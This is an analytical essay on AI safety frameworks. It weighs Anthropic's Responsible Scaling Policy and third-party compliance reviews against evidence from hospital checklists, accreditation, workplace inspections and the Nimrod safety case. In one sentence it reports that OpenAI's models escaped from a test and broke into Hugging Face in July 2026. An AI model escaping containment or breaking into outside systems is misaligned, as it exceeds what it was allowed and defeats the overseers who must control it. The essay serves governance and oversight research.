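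Counting errors also treats them all alike, even though holding back a safe model costs money and releasing a dangerous one may kill people. A strict rule with many errors could be worth following if nearly all of them were needless delays. A lenient rule instead lets dangerous models through. Managers can do more than a lenient rule requires, so following it need not make them less careful, but it will rarely stop them when they are careless.

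### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

Most of the evidence about how a framework affects decisions inside an AI company comes from Karnofsky. He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it and described the results in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post defending the revision.

By Karnofsky's account, the policy's clearest success was the defence against jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons. Researchers prioritised the classifiers used in this defence largely because the policy called for strong protection, but they could not deploy them alone. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that run the models and keep the classifiers fast and cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who could have an exemption, and worked with the outside platforms that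 also offer Anthropic's models. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. It helped that everyone knew the company had published the goal and its leaders supported it. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same level of protection without something very like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

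The effect on security was mixed. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security work faster and to concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights. One measure limits how quickly data can leave the company's systems, so stealing a very large file takes a long time. Karnofsky considers this focus a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

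Staff also disagreed about what the security standard meant. Some thought it required Anthropic to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he calls unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he thinks the company would probably have met that lower standard without the limits on data.

Karnofsky warns that people who find a requirement unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its wording and forget its purpose. An engineer who thinks a test is pointless, for example, may run the least demanding version that meets the requirement. The company would then have followed its framework but learned very little about the model.

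### When honesty triggers a pause

The policy's higher levels caused a different problem. In October 2024, *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* repeated the company's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* described one of the later thresholds as the ability to help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical and biological weapons. Staff generally understood that a model this capable would need protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross such thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build the defences in that time without a pause, possibly of years, or something equally drastic.

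Declaring that a model had crossed the line could therefore have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track, but he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund list this incentive among the justifications for the revision and add that it could give a misleading picture of the risk.

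A severe rule can prevent less harm than a mild one if it makes staff less willing to admit that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose ten equally dangerous models cross one. If the consequence is extra security work that halves the risk from a model, staff might admit to eight of the crossings, which would remove 40% of the total risk. If the consequence is a pause that removes all the risk from a model, they might admit to only three, which would remove 30%. The severe rule would do better if they admitted to five. Which rule is better therefore depends on how much a severe consequence distorts the assessment, and nobody has measured that.

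Events since February 2026 give Karnofsky some support. In November Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which by then no longer implied a pause. Outsiders still had doubts about its assessments. METR questioned the method of a risk report but agreed that the risk was low, as thezvi noted in October. OpenAI rated Astra Critical under a framework that still called for a halt, which counts somewhat against Karnofsky. But by then OpenAI had outlined the safeguards that would let it continue, so the rating was much less of a setback than a pause of years would have been.

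Much of this account comes from one insider, Karnofsky. Outsiders can see that Anthropic built the classifiers, but they can't confirm that it would have built weaker ones without the policy, that other security work suffered, or that anyone felt pressure to play down a model's abilities. Karnofsky led the revision and had a reason to stress the old policy's faults. But he is partly criticising his own work. He promoted such policies in 2023 and, as a commenter on his post pointed out, once wrote a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Mentioning the pressure was also unlikely to help Anthropic, because it invites doubts about the company's past assessments.

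### Goals that a company can reach

Karnofsky concludes that a public goal works best as a forcing function when it is ambitious but achievable. He says he runs a faster five kilometres when trying to beat his own record than when trying to beat the world record. The jailbreak goal was difficult but proved achievable. But with the goal of keeping out state attackers, staff could either gamble on long shots or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

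He also wants goals that will still seem worthwhile if circumstances change, since people who work on one safeguard are not working on another. When Anthropic drew up its new roadmap, staff asked who would have to do the work, whether those people thought it was possible, and when the company might regret the commitment. Missing a goal mainly leads to embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews.

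A duty to explain can have a similar effect. Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025. When staff later considered changing a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to justify the change in the next update. This discouraged staff from weakening the safeguards but didn't forbid it.

Many critics draw the opposite lesson. They expect AI companies to do the wrong thing when it matters, so they want rules that leave as little room as possible for motivated reasoning. Mowshowitz objects that a company can always write a safety case that it finds convincing if enough depends on it. A company that sets only achievable goals also has to decide what is achievable, and commercial pressure can distort that judgement as easily as any other.

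Karnofsky accepts that the worry is fair but says rigid commitments are harder to get right than he had thought. He had expected tests to show fairly clearly when a model became dangerous. But more than nine months after adopting its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, although it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. A strict rule gives little protection when nobody can tell whether it applies, because people can reason their way to the convenient answer about whether it does.

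This reply is convincing for thresholds of dangerous ability, but less so for simpler requirements. A company knows whether it has switched off a classifier or published a report. Rigid rules make more sense for requirements like these, because there is less to argue about and following a mistaken rule usually does less harm.

### Practice and predictability

Following a framework might also give teams practice at working together and make the company easier to predict. These benefits depend less directly on whether the framework requires the right things.

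Karnofsky thinks some of what Anthropic's teams learned from the jailbreak work will help them build future defences against misuse. If so, a rule aimed at the wrong danger can still leave a company better prepared. But the teams learned this by doing something difficult, and a weak framework that requires only what a company already does gives its staff nothing new to practise. A duty to publish a monthly report might make staff better at collecting information from each other, but it would not teach them to keep a classifier running on several platforms. It is also unclear how far such skills carry over to other safety work. Anthropic admitted making errors while it developed Mythos, months after it had put the ASL-3 protections in place.

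Schelling observed that people gain influence over others by restricting their own freedom of choice. If a government can predict what a company will do at a given threshold, it can prepare, and a rival that expects the company to hold back may be more willing to do the same. thezvi lists harder coordination among the downsides of dropping Anthropic's commitments. But predictability helps only if others respond well to what they predict. In the flood-plain example, people who know that no dam will be built stay away. Karnofsky, however, believes that some of Anthropic's competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity, and a pause they could predict would be easier to exploit.

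A weak framework with definite terms can make a company quite predictable. Suppose a company says it will maintain its current safeguards and publish its risk reports, but will not pause alone, and then does exactly that. Rivals learn that it will go on competing, which gives them no reason to slow down. More usefully, governments learn that they cannot leave the remaining risk to the company. Karnofsky hopes regulators will draw this conclusion from version 3.0, although he has found that lawmakers are more willing to require what companies already do. If a lawmaker leaves something out of a bill because a company's framework covers it, the lawmaker is relying on the company to follow that framework, however little it requires.

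## What medicine and industry show about compliance and safety

Hospitals and factories are the best available places to test whether following procedures makes people safer, because enough people have been hurt or killed in them for researchers to detect an effect.

Hospitals that follow their procedures may have fewer deaths because well-run hospitals are more likely to comply, which researchers call selection, or because complying itself improves care. If selection were the only reason, compliance would still have value as evidence, since patients could expect better care at hospitals that comply, but a badly run hospital would gain nothing by starting to comply. If compliance does improve care, the benefit may still come from what the rules require. For example, when a rule to give antibiotics before surgery prevents infections, it does so because patients receive the antibiotics, and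 a hospital that gave them without the rule would do just as well.

### One checklist, two results

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a 19-item surgical checklist that the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Staff introduce themselves, confirm who the patient is, check that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour, and count the sponges afterwards. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients at eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, before and after the hospitals adopted the checklist.

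Their results led hospitals around the world to adopt the checklist. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three months of operations before each hospital introduced its checklist with three months afterwards.

| | WHO study | Ontario |
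|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| Compliance | All six measured steps: 34% of patients, then 57% | Hospitals' own reports: 98% or more after June 2010 |

The fall in deaths in Ontario could have been due to chance. The plausible range ran from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with the near-halving in the WHO study. Differences in the patients explain little of this gap. About 60% of Ontario's patients were having same-day surgery, against about 10% in the WHO study, so its hospitals had less room to improve. But even among patients who stayed in hospital, deaths in Ontario fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%.

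Ontario's hospitals reported far higher compliance than the WHO study recorded in its eight hospitals, but the two figures measure different things. In the WHO study, data collectors and surgical teams recorded whether each patient received six safety steps. Ontario's hospitals reported how often they had used the checklist, typically relying on a coordinator, often a nurse, to judge whether the team had completed it. A hospital could report 99% even if the nurse ticked every box before the surgeon was ready to take part. Urbach and colleagues accept that poor adherence, despite the high reported figures, may explain their result. They also note that the ministry required no formal team training, though nearly all the hospitals ran some programme to introduce the checklist.

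Results from individual hospitals in the WHO study show that a compliance score can be misleading. At one hospital, staff completed all six measured steps for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Something other than those six steps must have changed. It may have been the team briefings, or staff may have worked more carefully because they knew about the study, although Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room did not account for the improvement. At another hospital, no patient received all six steps in either period, because staff hardly ever did the required airway check. A score that counted only full compliance would have stayed at zero, even though the share of patients who got their antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96% and complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%.

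Both studies compare the same hospitals at two times, so differences between good and bad hospitals can't explain the changes. But the selection of hospitals may explain why the two studies' results differ. Each hospital in the WHO study had a local investigator to lead the project and managers who supported it, whereas Ontario's ministry put pressure on every hospital, enthusiastic or not. Urbach and colleagues compared early adopters with late ones and found no effect of enthusiasm, but adoption date is a crude measure of it.

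Selection can also affect results within a single hospital. Urbach and colleagues describe one in the Netherlands where staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations. Among those patients, the odds of death were about a quarter of what they had been before the checklist, while patients with a partly completed or blank checklist did no better than before. But a team rushing to save someone who is bleeding to death is more likely to skip the form, and the patient is more likely to die whether or not the team fills it in, so the difference doesn't by itself show that thorough compliance saves lives. Urbach and colleagues think selection probably explains much of the bad result for incomplete checklists.

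Later work has not settled the matter. Lacassie, Ferdinand and colleagues (2016), in *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, studied 70,639 surgical cases at a Chilean hospital and found that the odds of death were almost 30% lower after the hospital introduced the checklist. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, reached the conclusion in its title. *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists* (Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, 2017) describes a team in South Carolina that had seen uneven results elsewhere and gave hospitals a voluntary twelve-part programme instead of just the form. The team believed that a checklist works only if surgical teams change their behaviour.

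The checklist therefore offers little evidence that a record of compliance is worth much by itself. Ontario's hospitals had a sensible procedure and an almost perfect record of using it, but their patients were about as likely to die as before.

### Accredited hospitals

To receive payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, American hospitals need either accreditation from an approved private body or an inspection by their state. About three-quarters pay for accreditation, mostly from the Joint Commission. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that relied on state inspections, using 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 and over.

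Among patients with any of 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others. That difference of four deaths per thousand patients would matter if it were real, but it did not meet the strict threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set in advance. For six common operations, the death rate was 2.4% in both groups of hospitals. Medical patients at accredited hospitals were slightly less likely to be readmitted within 30 days (22.4% against 23.2%), but patients rated those hospitals slightly lower.

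Selection effects should have made accredited hospitals look better in this comparison. Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, told reporters that big, wealthy hospitals were more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation and that people expected better results from them, according to the Advisory Board (2018). The researchers adjusted for size, teaching status, location and other factors. Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected that 93% of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, which makes the two groups hard to compare even after adjustment. He also argued that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve.

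State inspectors visited the hospitals without accreditation, so the study also cannot show what would happen without any inspection. It does suggest that patients learn little from accreditation, which costs more than state inspection. Lam and colleagues note that accreditation inspectors look mainly at a hospital's structure and processes and less at patients' outcomes.

Other studies are more favorable to accreditation. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 review, counted 15 studies that found better clinical outcomes and five that found no benefit. Some of them, from the United States and Denmark, found lower mortality at hospitals that complied more fully with the standards, but those could easily have been better hospitals to begin with. A study of South Korean hospitals, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients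 with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*, avoids that problem by following the same hospitals over time. Deaths from heart attacks and strokes fell after accreditation, with no significant change in staffing or in the kinds of patients. But treatment may have been improving anyway, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate that improvement from the effect of accreditation.

The Joint Commission's inspectors arrive at hospitals unannounced. AHRQ PSNet's *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (2018) describes a study of 1,984 hospitals that compared patients admitted during an inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Patients admitted during the inspection were less likely to die within 30 days, and mortality returned to its earlier level once the inspectors left.

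Selection can hardly explain this, because patients did not know when the inspectors would come, and a badly run hospital does not become well run for just one week. The rules also stayed the same, so the study comes close to comparing different levels of adherence to the same rules, and it suggests that patients benefit when staff take those rules seriously. But nobody recorded which rules staff followed more closely. Staff may just have been more alert, and some of the benefit may have come from care that no rule required. The hospitals were accredited throughout, so patients could not have used accreditation to tell which weeks were safer.

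### Certificates and inspections at work

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing workplace safety, and the newer ISO 45001 is based on it. A company could be certified by putting certain processes and procedures in place, without showing that few of its workers got hurt. This makes the standard a closer match for AI safety frameworks than the surgical checklist, which consists mostly of steps known to protect patients.

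Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury figures for American workplaces. They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, and that certification then reduced the number of cases by an estimated 20%.

To separate the two, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed. Suppose cases fall from 50 to 36 at the certified workplaces and from 50 to 45 at the others. The certified group would probably have fallen to 45 without the certificate, so the researchers would credit certification with preventing 9 cases, or 20% of the 45. This method cannot fully account for when companies seek certification. A company may apply just after hiring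 a manager who cares about safety, and that manager might have reduced injuries without the certificate.

This is some of the best evidence that procedure can help even when a standard doesn't specify results. A company that has to look for hazards regularly may fix things that nobody told it to fix. The selection result also supports treating a certificate as evidence, though it may not hold everywhere. In Spain, the certificate has been more common in industries with worse accident records and has been only loosely connected with safety. In British Columbia, firms in a similar certification scheme had 12 to 17% fewer serious injuries than others, according to IWH's *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries*. But Christopher McLeod, who led the study, said its design did not allow him to conclude that taking part had caused the difference.

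Random selection avoids most of these difficulties. Ordinary comparisons can make inspections look useless or even harmful, because inspectors often go where there has just been an accident or a complaint, as AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) explains. California's safety agency, however, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces. Injuries fell by about 9.5% after an inspection and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence moderate, because the researchers did not have the list the agency had drawn from and had to choose the comparison group themselves.

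The same three researchers then studied a federal lottery that selected workplaces for inspection from 13,251 of the country's more hazardous ones. Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, summarises the results in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Workplaces picked by the lottery had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years. Only 80% of them were inspected, so the estimated effect of an inspection itself was larger, at 4%. Chance could not quite be ruled out as the explanation. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), puts the effect at 9% over five years, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection. Part of the gap may arise because inspectors visited 24% of the comparison group in later years, which makes the foundation's figure conservative.

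These studies show an effect with very little selection bias, but they measure the effect of enforcement. Government inspectors check a workplace against rules it didn't write and can penalise it for breaking them. A company that chooses to follow its own document has no outside rules to meet and no inspector who can penalise it, so the fall in injuries is much more direct evidence for outside inspection than for voluntary adherence.

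### How procedure comes apart from safety

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt and keep many formal structures that do little for their work because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. A school or hospital with the expected offices and plans finds it easier to get money and public trust, whether or not these improve the teaching or the care. If the procedures get in the way of daily work, staff may maintain them for show and do the work another way. Managers then have a reason to avoid close inspection, which might expose the gap.

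This kind of ceremonial compliance can happen without anyone lying. Ontario's ministry asked hospitals for a percentage, and a coordinator who ticked a box for each operation could honestly report one. Nobody has shown that this happened there, but it would explain how compliance could reach 98% without much change in what surgical teams did.

A more recent account comes from Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*. By safety work they mean everything an organisation does mainly for the purpose of managing safety, such as audits, training records and risk assessments. The safety of work is the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is mostly a performance, which may contribute to preventing injuries but has other purposes too. The critical blog post *Smoke Screen Safety* lists the four kinds they distinguish:

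- social safety, which affirms that the organisation values safety
- demonstrated safety, which proves it to outsiders
- administrative safety, which sets rules and follows them
- physical safety, which changes the workplace itself.

Only physical safety directly changes what can hurt someone. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety staff concentrated on the other kinds of safety and often could not say what their tasks were meant to achieve.

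On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe, a danger created by design changes made decades earlier. The Nimrod had a safety case, a document meant to identify every serious hazard and show how the operator controls it. In the UK government's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss.

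Instead, most of those involved assumed that a plane with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and treated the document as a box-ticking exercise. According to the summary of Haddon-Cave's report, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards open, including the one that probably destroyed the plane, and gave its customer the impression that it had finished. The Ministry of Defence's project team later classed that hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without having read any of BAE's reports.

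The people involved in the Nimrod case broke rules, so the case does not show that full compliance can fail. The project team did not follow its own safety plan, and QinetiQ's approval violated the relevant regulations. They had a long document with the right signatures, which gave the appearance of compliance. It produced false assurance, meaning confidence in a system's safety based on procedures that never tested whether it was safe. This can be worse than having no document, because people who know that nobody has checked a fuel system may check it themselves.

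In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety" across the armed forces. Outside consultants wrote many of the documents, sometimes without having seen the equipment. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had no part in writing its safety case, and very few knew it existed. Auditors checked how staff had produced a safety case but rarely checked its substance. He also quoted an official inquiry into a rail disaster, in which an experienced inspector had complained that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

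Yet Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted the armed forces to write shorter ones themselves, with a major role for crews and engineers, and to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. He regarded a good procedure as a way of making people think, and he objected to documents that had replaced thinking.

### How far this carries over to AI companies

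Researchers cannot repeat these studies on AI companies because there are too few companies and too few disasters. Suppose that following a framework halves a company's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, from 1% to 0.5%. If five companies follow their frameworks for ten years and five do not, there is a 47% chance that none of the ten causes a catastrophe, and the two groups would look equally safe. If exactly one company caused a catastrophe, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that it had followed its framework. The federal inspection study covered more than 13,000 workplaces, and injuries are much more common than catastrophes, but its main result still fell slightly short of statistical significance.

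Researchers could use smaller incidents as a proxy for catastrophes, as the factory studies used days off work as a proxy for deaths. They could count jailbreaks, stolen data or cases like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. But companies choose which incidents to disclose, so, as with breaches, the most candid company might look the worst. And nobody knows how well small incidents predict large ones.

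AI companies can test some safeguards more directly than hospitals can. A company can attack its own classifiers repeatedly and count how many attacks get through, whereas a surgeon cannot repeat an operation on a patient to measure how often a precaution fails. For safeguards against misuse, outsiders could therefore ask for these test results instead of inferring safety from the company's paperwork. This works less well for dangers that nobody knows how to simulate in a test.

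AI safety standards are new, which is a reason to expect less from complying with them. Long before the WHO wrote its checklist, trials had shown that giving antibiotics at the right time prevents infections after surgery, so a hospital that improved on this item could expect healthier patients. Few requirements in AI frameworks have similar evidence behind them. A company could run every required evaluation on time without anyone knowing whether the evaluations identify dangerous models. A checklist of proven precautions made no measurable difference to deaths across Ontario, so near-perfect compliance with unproven ones should provide little reassurance.

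Selection effects are also harder to interpret when companies write their own rules. An OHSAS certificate is informative partly because every company has to meet the same standard to get it. Likewise, a high compliance score in Denmark's hospital programme means a hospital did well against requirements it did not choose. An AI company that follows its own rules may be careful, or it may have chosen rules it was sure to follow. Comparing a company with its own past, as researchers did with the hospitals during inspections, would avoid this problem only if the company had not changed its rules in the meantime.

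The ways in which people can follow procedure without improving safety probably apply to AI better than the numbers do, because these failures depend on how people behave in organisations and not on surgery or aircraft. A risk report is partly what Rae and Provan call demonstrated safety, since one of its purposes is to show outsiders that the company takes the danger seriously. Anthropic's classifiers are closer to what they call physical safety. Karnofsky describes staff who satisfy the wording of a requirement they consider pointless, which is similar to the behaviour Haddon-Cave described.

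AI companies already avoid one of the faults he found, because their own staff write most of their safety documents and know the models far better than an outside consultant would. But the same people may want the model to be released, and a long run of releases without a catastrophe could lead them to assume that the next one is safe. The Nimrod's engineers had 30 years of flights to support that assumption and were still wrong, while an AI company has only a few years of experience with earlier, less capable models.

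## What a compliance review can establish, and whether it justifies trust

In 2024 Anthropic itself found its lapses, judged that they posed minimal risk, and decided how much to publish about them. An outside check would be more convincing. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) works out how a company could arrange one. In a compliance review, an independent party checks whether a company follows its framework. An adequacy review addresses the harder question of whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risk.

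### How a review works

No existing kind of firm is well suited to reviewing an AI company's compliance. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience of compliance work and of keeping clients' secrets, but they know little about advanced AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote. One solution is for an accounting firm to lead the review and subcontract an evaluation organisation.

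The reviewers' conclusions depend on what the company lets them see. Organisation charts and board minutes show who is supposed to do what. Internal reports and approval emails show whether staff set up the procedures, and interviews show whether they use them day to day. The most revealing evidence is technical, such as test results, system logs and access to the models. Deeper access makes the findings more reliable, but it also costs more and exposes more secrets.

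Many commitments are too vague to check, so the company can first turn them into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. If a company promises to keep a safety case accurate after it releases a model, for example, Homewood and colleagues suggest controls such as naming two people to monitor the safety case and meeting to discuss it after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and reports any that the company has not carried out.

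The company decides how much of the result to publish and whether a bad one will delay anything. In the cheapest version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm looks at high-level documents and grades the framework's commitments without turning them into controls, and the result delays no releases. The company then announces that a review took place. It could truthfully call the review independent, but outsiders would learn hardly anything from the announcement. In the most thorough version, accountants and AI specialists examine every kind of evidence each year, and the company publishes a summary and delays some releases if it fails in important areas.

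Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely. People tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. A review also gives the board an account of the company that doesn't come from the executives the board supervises. Companies might also feel less pressure to release untested models if they could see that their rivals were keeping to their safeguards. Most of the research behind these predictions comes from auditing in other fields, and it examines whether people follow rules without testing whether the rules protect anyone.

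Reviews can also go wrong. A reviewer who wants to keep a large client may be too generous, and staff may keep quiet because they fear retaliation or stand to gain from a release. Homewood and colleagues warn that if the reviewer passes a company that has broken its framework, the result is a false sense of security. An accurate report that a company did everything in its framework may mislead readers just as badly if they take it to mean that the models are safe.

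### One clause turned into controls

Suppose a framework contains this clause: "Before releasing a model, we will test whether it can give a beginner substantial help in making a biological weapon, and senior staff will review the results." The company turns the clause into five controls, and the reviewer finds evidence that staff carried out all five.

| Control | Evidence | How the tests could still be poor |
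|---|---|---|
| Staff write a test plan before testing begins | A dated plan | The plan covers textbook knowledge but not laboratory work, where beginners usually fail |
| Staff run every test on the version due for release | Complete logs | The model gets only one attempt at each task |
| A second team repeats some of the tests | Matching results | The second team repeats the same weak tests |
| A biologist approves the results | A signature | The biologist has no experience of drawing out a model's abilities |
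| Senior staff receive the results five days before release | An email and minutes | They see the scores but no estimate of what better tests would find |

Giving a model only one attempt at each task can cause a company to miss a dangerous ability. Suppose the model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 20 attempts, and the company gives it one attempt at each of ten such tasks. The chance that it fails all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the company will probably record no successes. An attacker who tries one of those tasks 100 times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's lapses in 2024 included tests that did not take the best of several attempts.

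The company could add a sixth control requiring the tests to draw out the model's full abilities. To check it, the reviewer would have to judge how good the tests were, which is an adequacy review of that part of the framework. Otherwise the reviewer could only check that an expert had signed a statement that the tests were good, which has the same weakness as the biologist's signature. A compliance review is easiest to complete without this control, although no other control provides as much evidence about safety.

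### What Anthropic and G42 have promised

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, commits the company to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The review is to focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, has committed to annual external audits.

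Both companies had made their commitments by 2025, when Homewood and colleagues wrote about them, so each should have had at least one review by now. Neither appears to have published any results. Anthropic's policy does not require it to publish the review, name the reviewer or do anything in particular if it fails the review. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a review went well, went badly or never took place.

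The policy has a separate and more demanding procedure for outside reviews of risk reports. The reviewer receives the report with almost nothing removed and judges whether its reasoning is sound, whether it contains enough information and whether Anthropic was right to withhold parts of it from the public. This makes it an adequacy review, at least of Anthropic's case that the risk is acceptable. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days and may restrict what the reviewer publishes only to protect confidential information.

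Unless the Trust asks for one, an outside review of a risk report is compulsory only if both the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't properly assess the risk. Anthropic's executives, its board or the Trust decide whether too much is missing. The first condition is more awkward, because Anthropic has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold before the policy requires anyone else to look, and an outside opinion would be especially useful in making that decision.

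The meaning of the first condition is also unclear now. Anthropic's November finding that it had met the threshold rested partly on models it had yet to build, so someone could argue that no existing model has crossed the threshold and that the next risk report needs no outside review. A table elsewhere in the policy lists outside review among Anthropic's plans for this threshold without mentioning missing information, but according to a footnote, the table adds no plans of its own. A compliance reviewer would have to choose an interpretation before deciding whether Anthropic had complied, and the policy leaves such judgement calls to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

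### Scores for the frameworks

A company can easily get a clean compliance review if its framework requires very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI measured how much twelve frameworks required, using 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it makes decisions about them. The researchers gave reasons for each of the 780 scores and suggested an improvement for each.

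Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have improved a good deal using existing practices. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

Scores for oversight within the companies were also poor. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit, in which staff independently check the company's controls. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, although Anthropic scored 75%.

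These scores do not show which company's models are safest. Stelling and colleagues graded the text of the frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. They mostly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they finished before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. But the scores help to interpret a compliance review. Cohere and Anthropic could each have passed one perfectly in December 2025, but the results would have meant different things because their frameworks contained different commitments.

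The researchers also found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important actions, including pauses in development, so a reviewer can't show that a company broke its commitment by not acting.

### From compliance to trust

Someone who trusts a company because it passed a compliance review is relying on an argument like this:

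1. The company follows its framework.
2. If the company follows its framework, risk stays at an acceptable level.
3. So the company can be trusted to keep risk at an acceptable level.

A compliance review can support the claim that a developer follows its framework, but only for the controls the reviewer tested and the period covered. It does not show that the framework is adequate, and trust requires both. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 70% chance that the developer complies and a 30% chance that the framework is adequate. If the two are independent, there is a 21% chance that both are true. A clean compliance review might raise the first figure to 95%, which would raise the chance of both to 28.5%. Even perfect proof of compliance could not raise it above 30%. An adequacy review that raised the second figure to 60% would bring the chance of both to 42% without any compliance review.

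A company might keep risk acceptable in some other way, for example by doing much more than its framework requires. But then the reason to trust it would be what it did beyond the framework. Anthropic's framework no longer supports the second premise, since the company could carry out all its own plans while risk across the industry stayed high.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, thinks people should aim to trust those who are trustworthy and not those who aren't, rather than simply to trust more. That requires judging whether someone is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. She would, for example, trust a teacher she knows to teach small children to read, but not to drive the school minibus.

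A clean compliance review is good evidence that a company is reliable, meaning that it does what it said it would do. It is weaker evidence of honesty, because the reviewer compares the company's conduct with its commitments and may never check whether its public statements about risk are candid. It is weakest as evidence of competence, because it can establish that staff can run a procedure, while people exposed to the risk need them to be good at judging how dangerous a model is. It would be reasonable to trust a company with a clean review to run the tests on its list, but not yet to know whether they are the right tests.

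O'Neill also criticised auditing. She complained in her lectures that regulators judged schools, hospitals and other public services by indicators that were easy to measure and control, which pushed professionals towards the indicators and away from good work. Her complaint fits the evidence from American hospitals, where accreditation was a poor guide to patients' chances of survival. She preferred "intelligent accountability", in which independent people who understand the work judge it directly, and an adequacy review comes closer to this.

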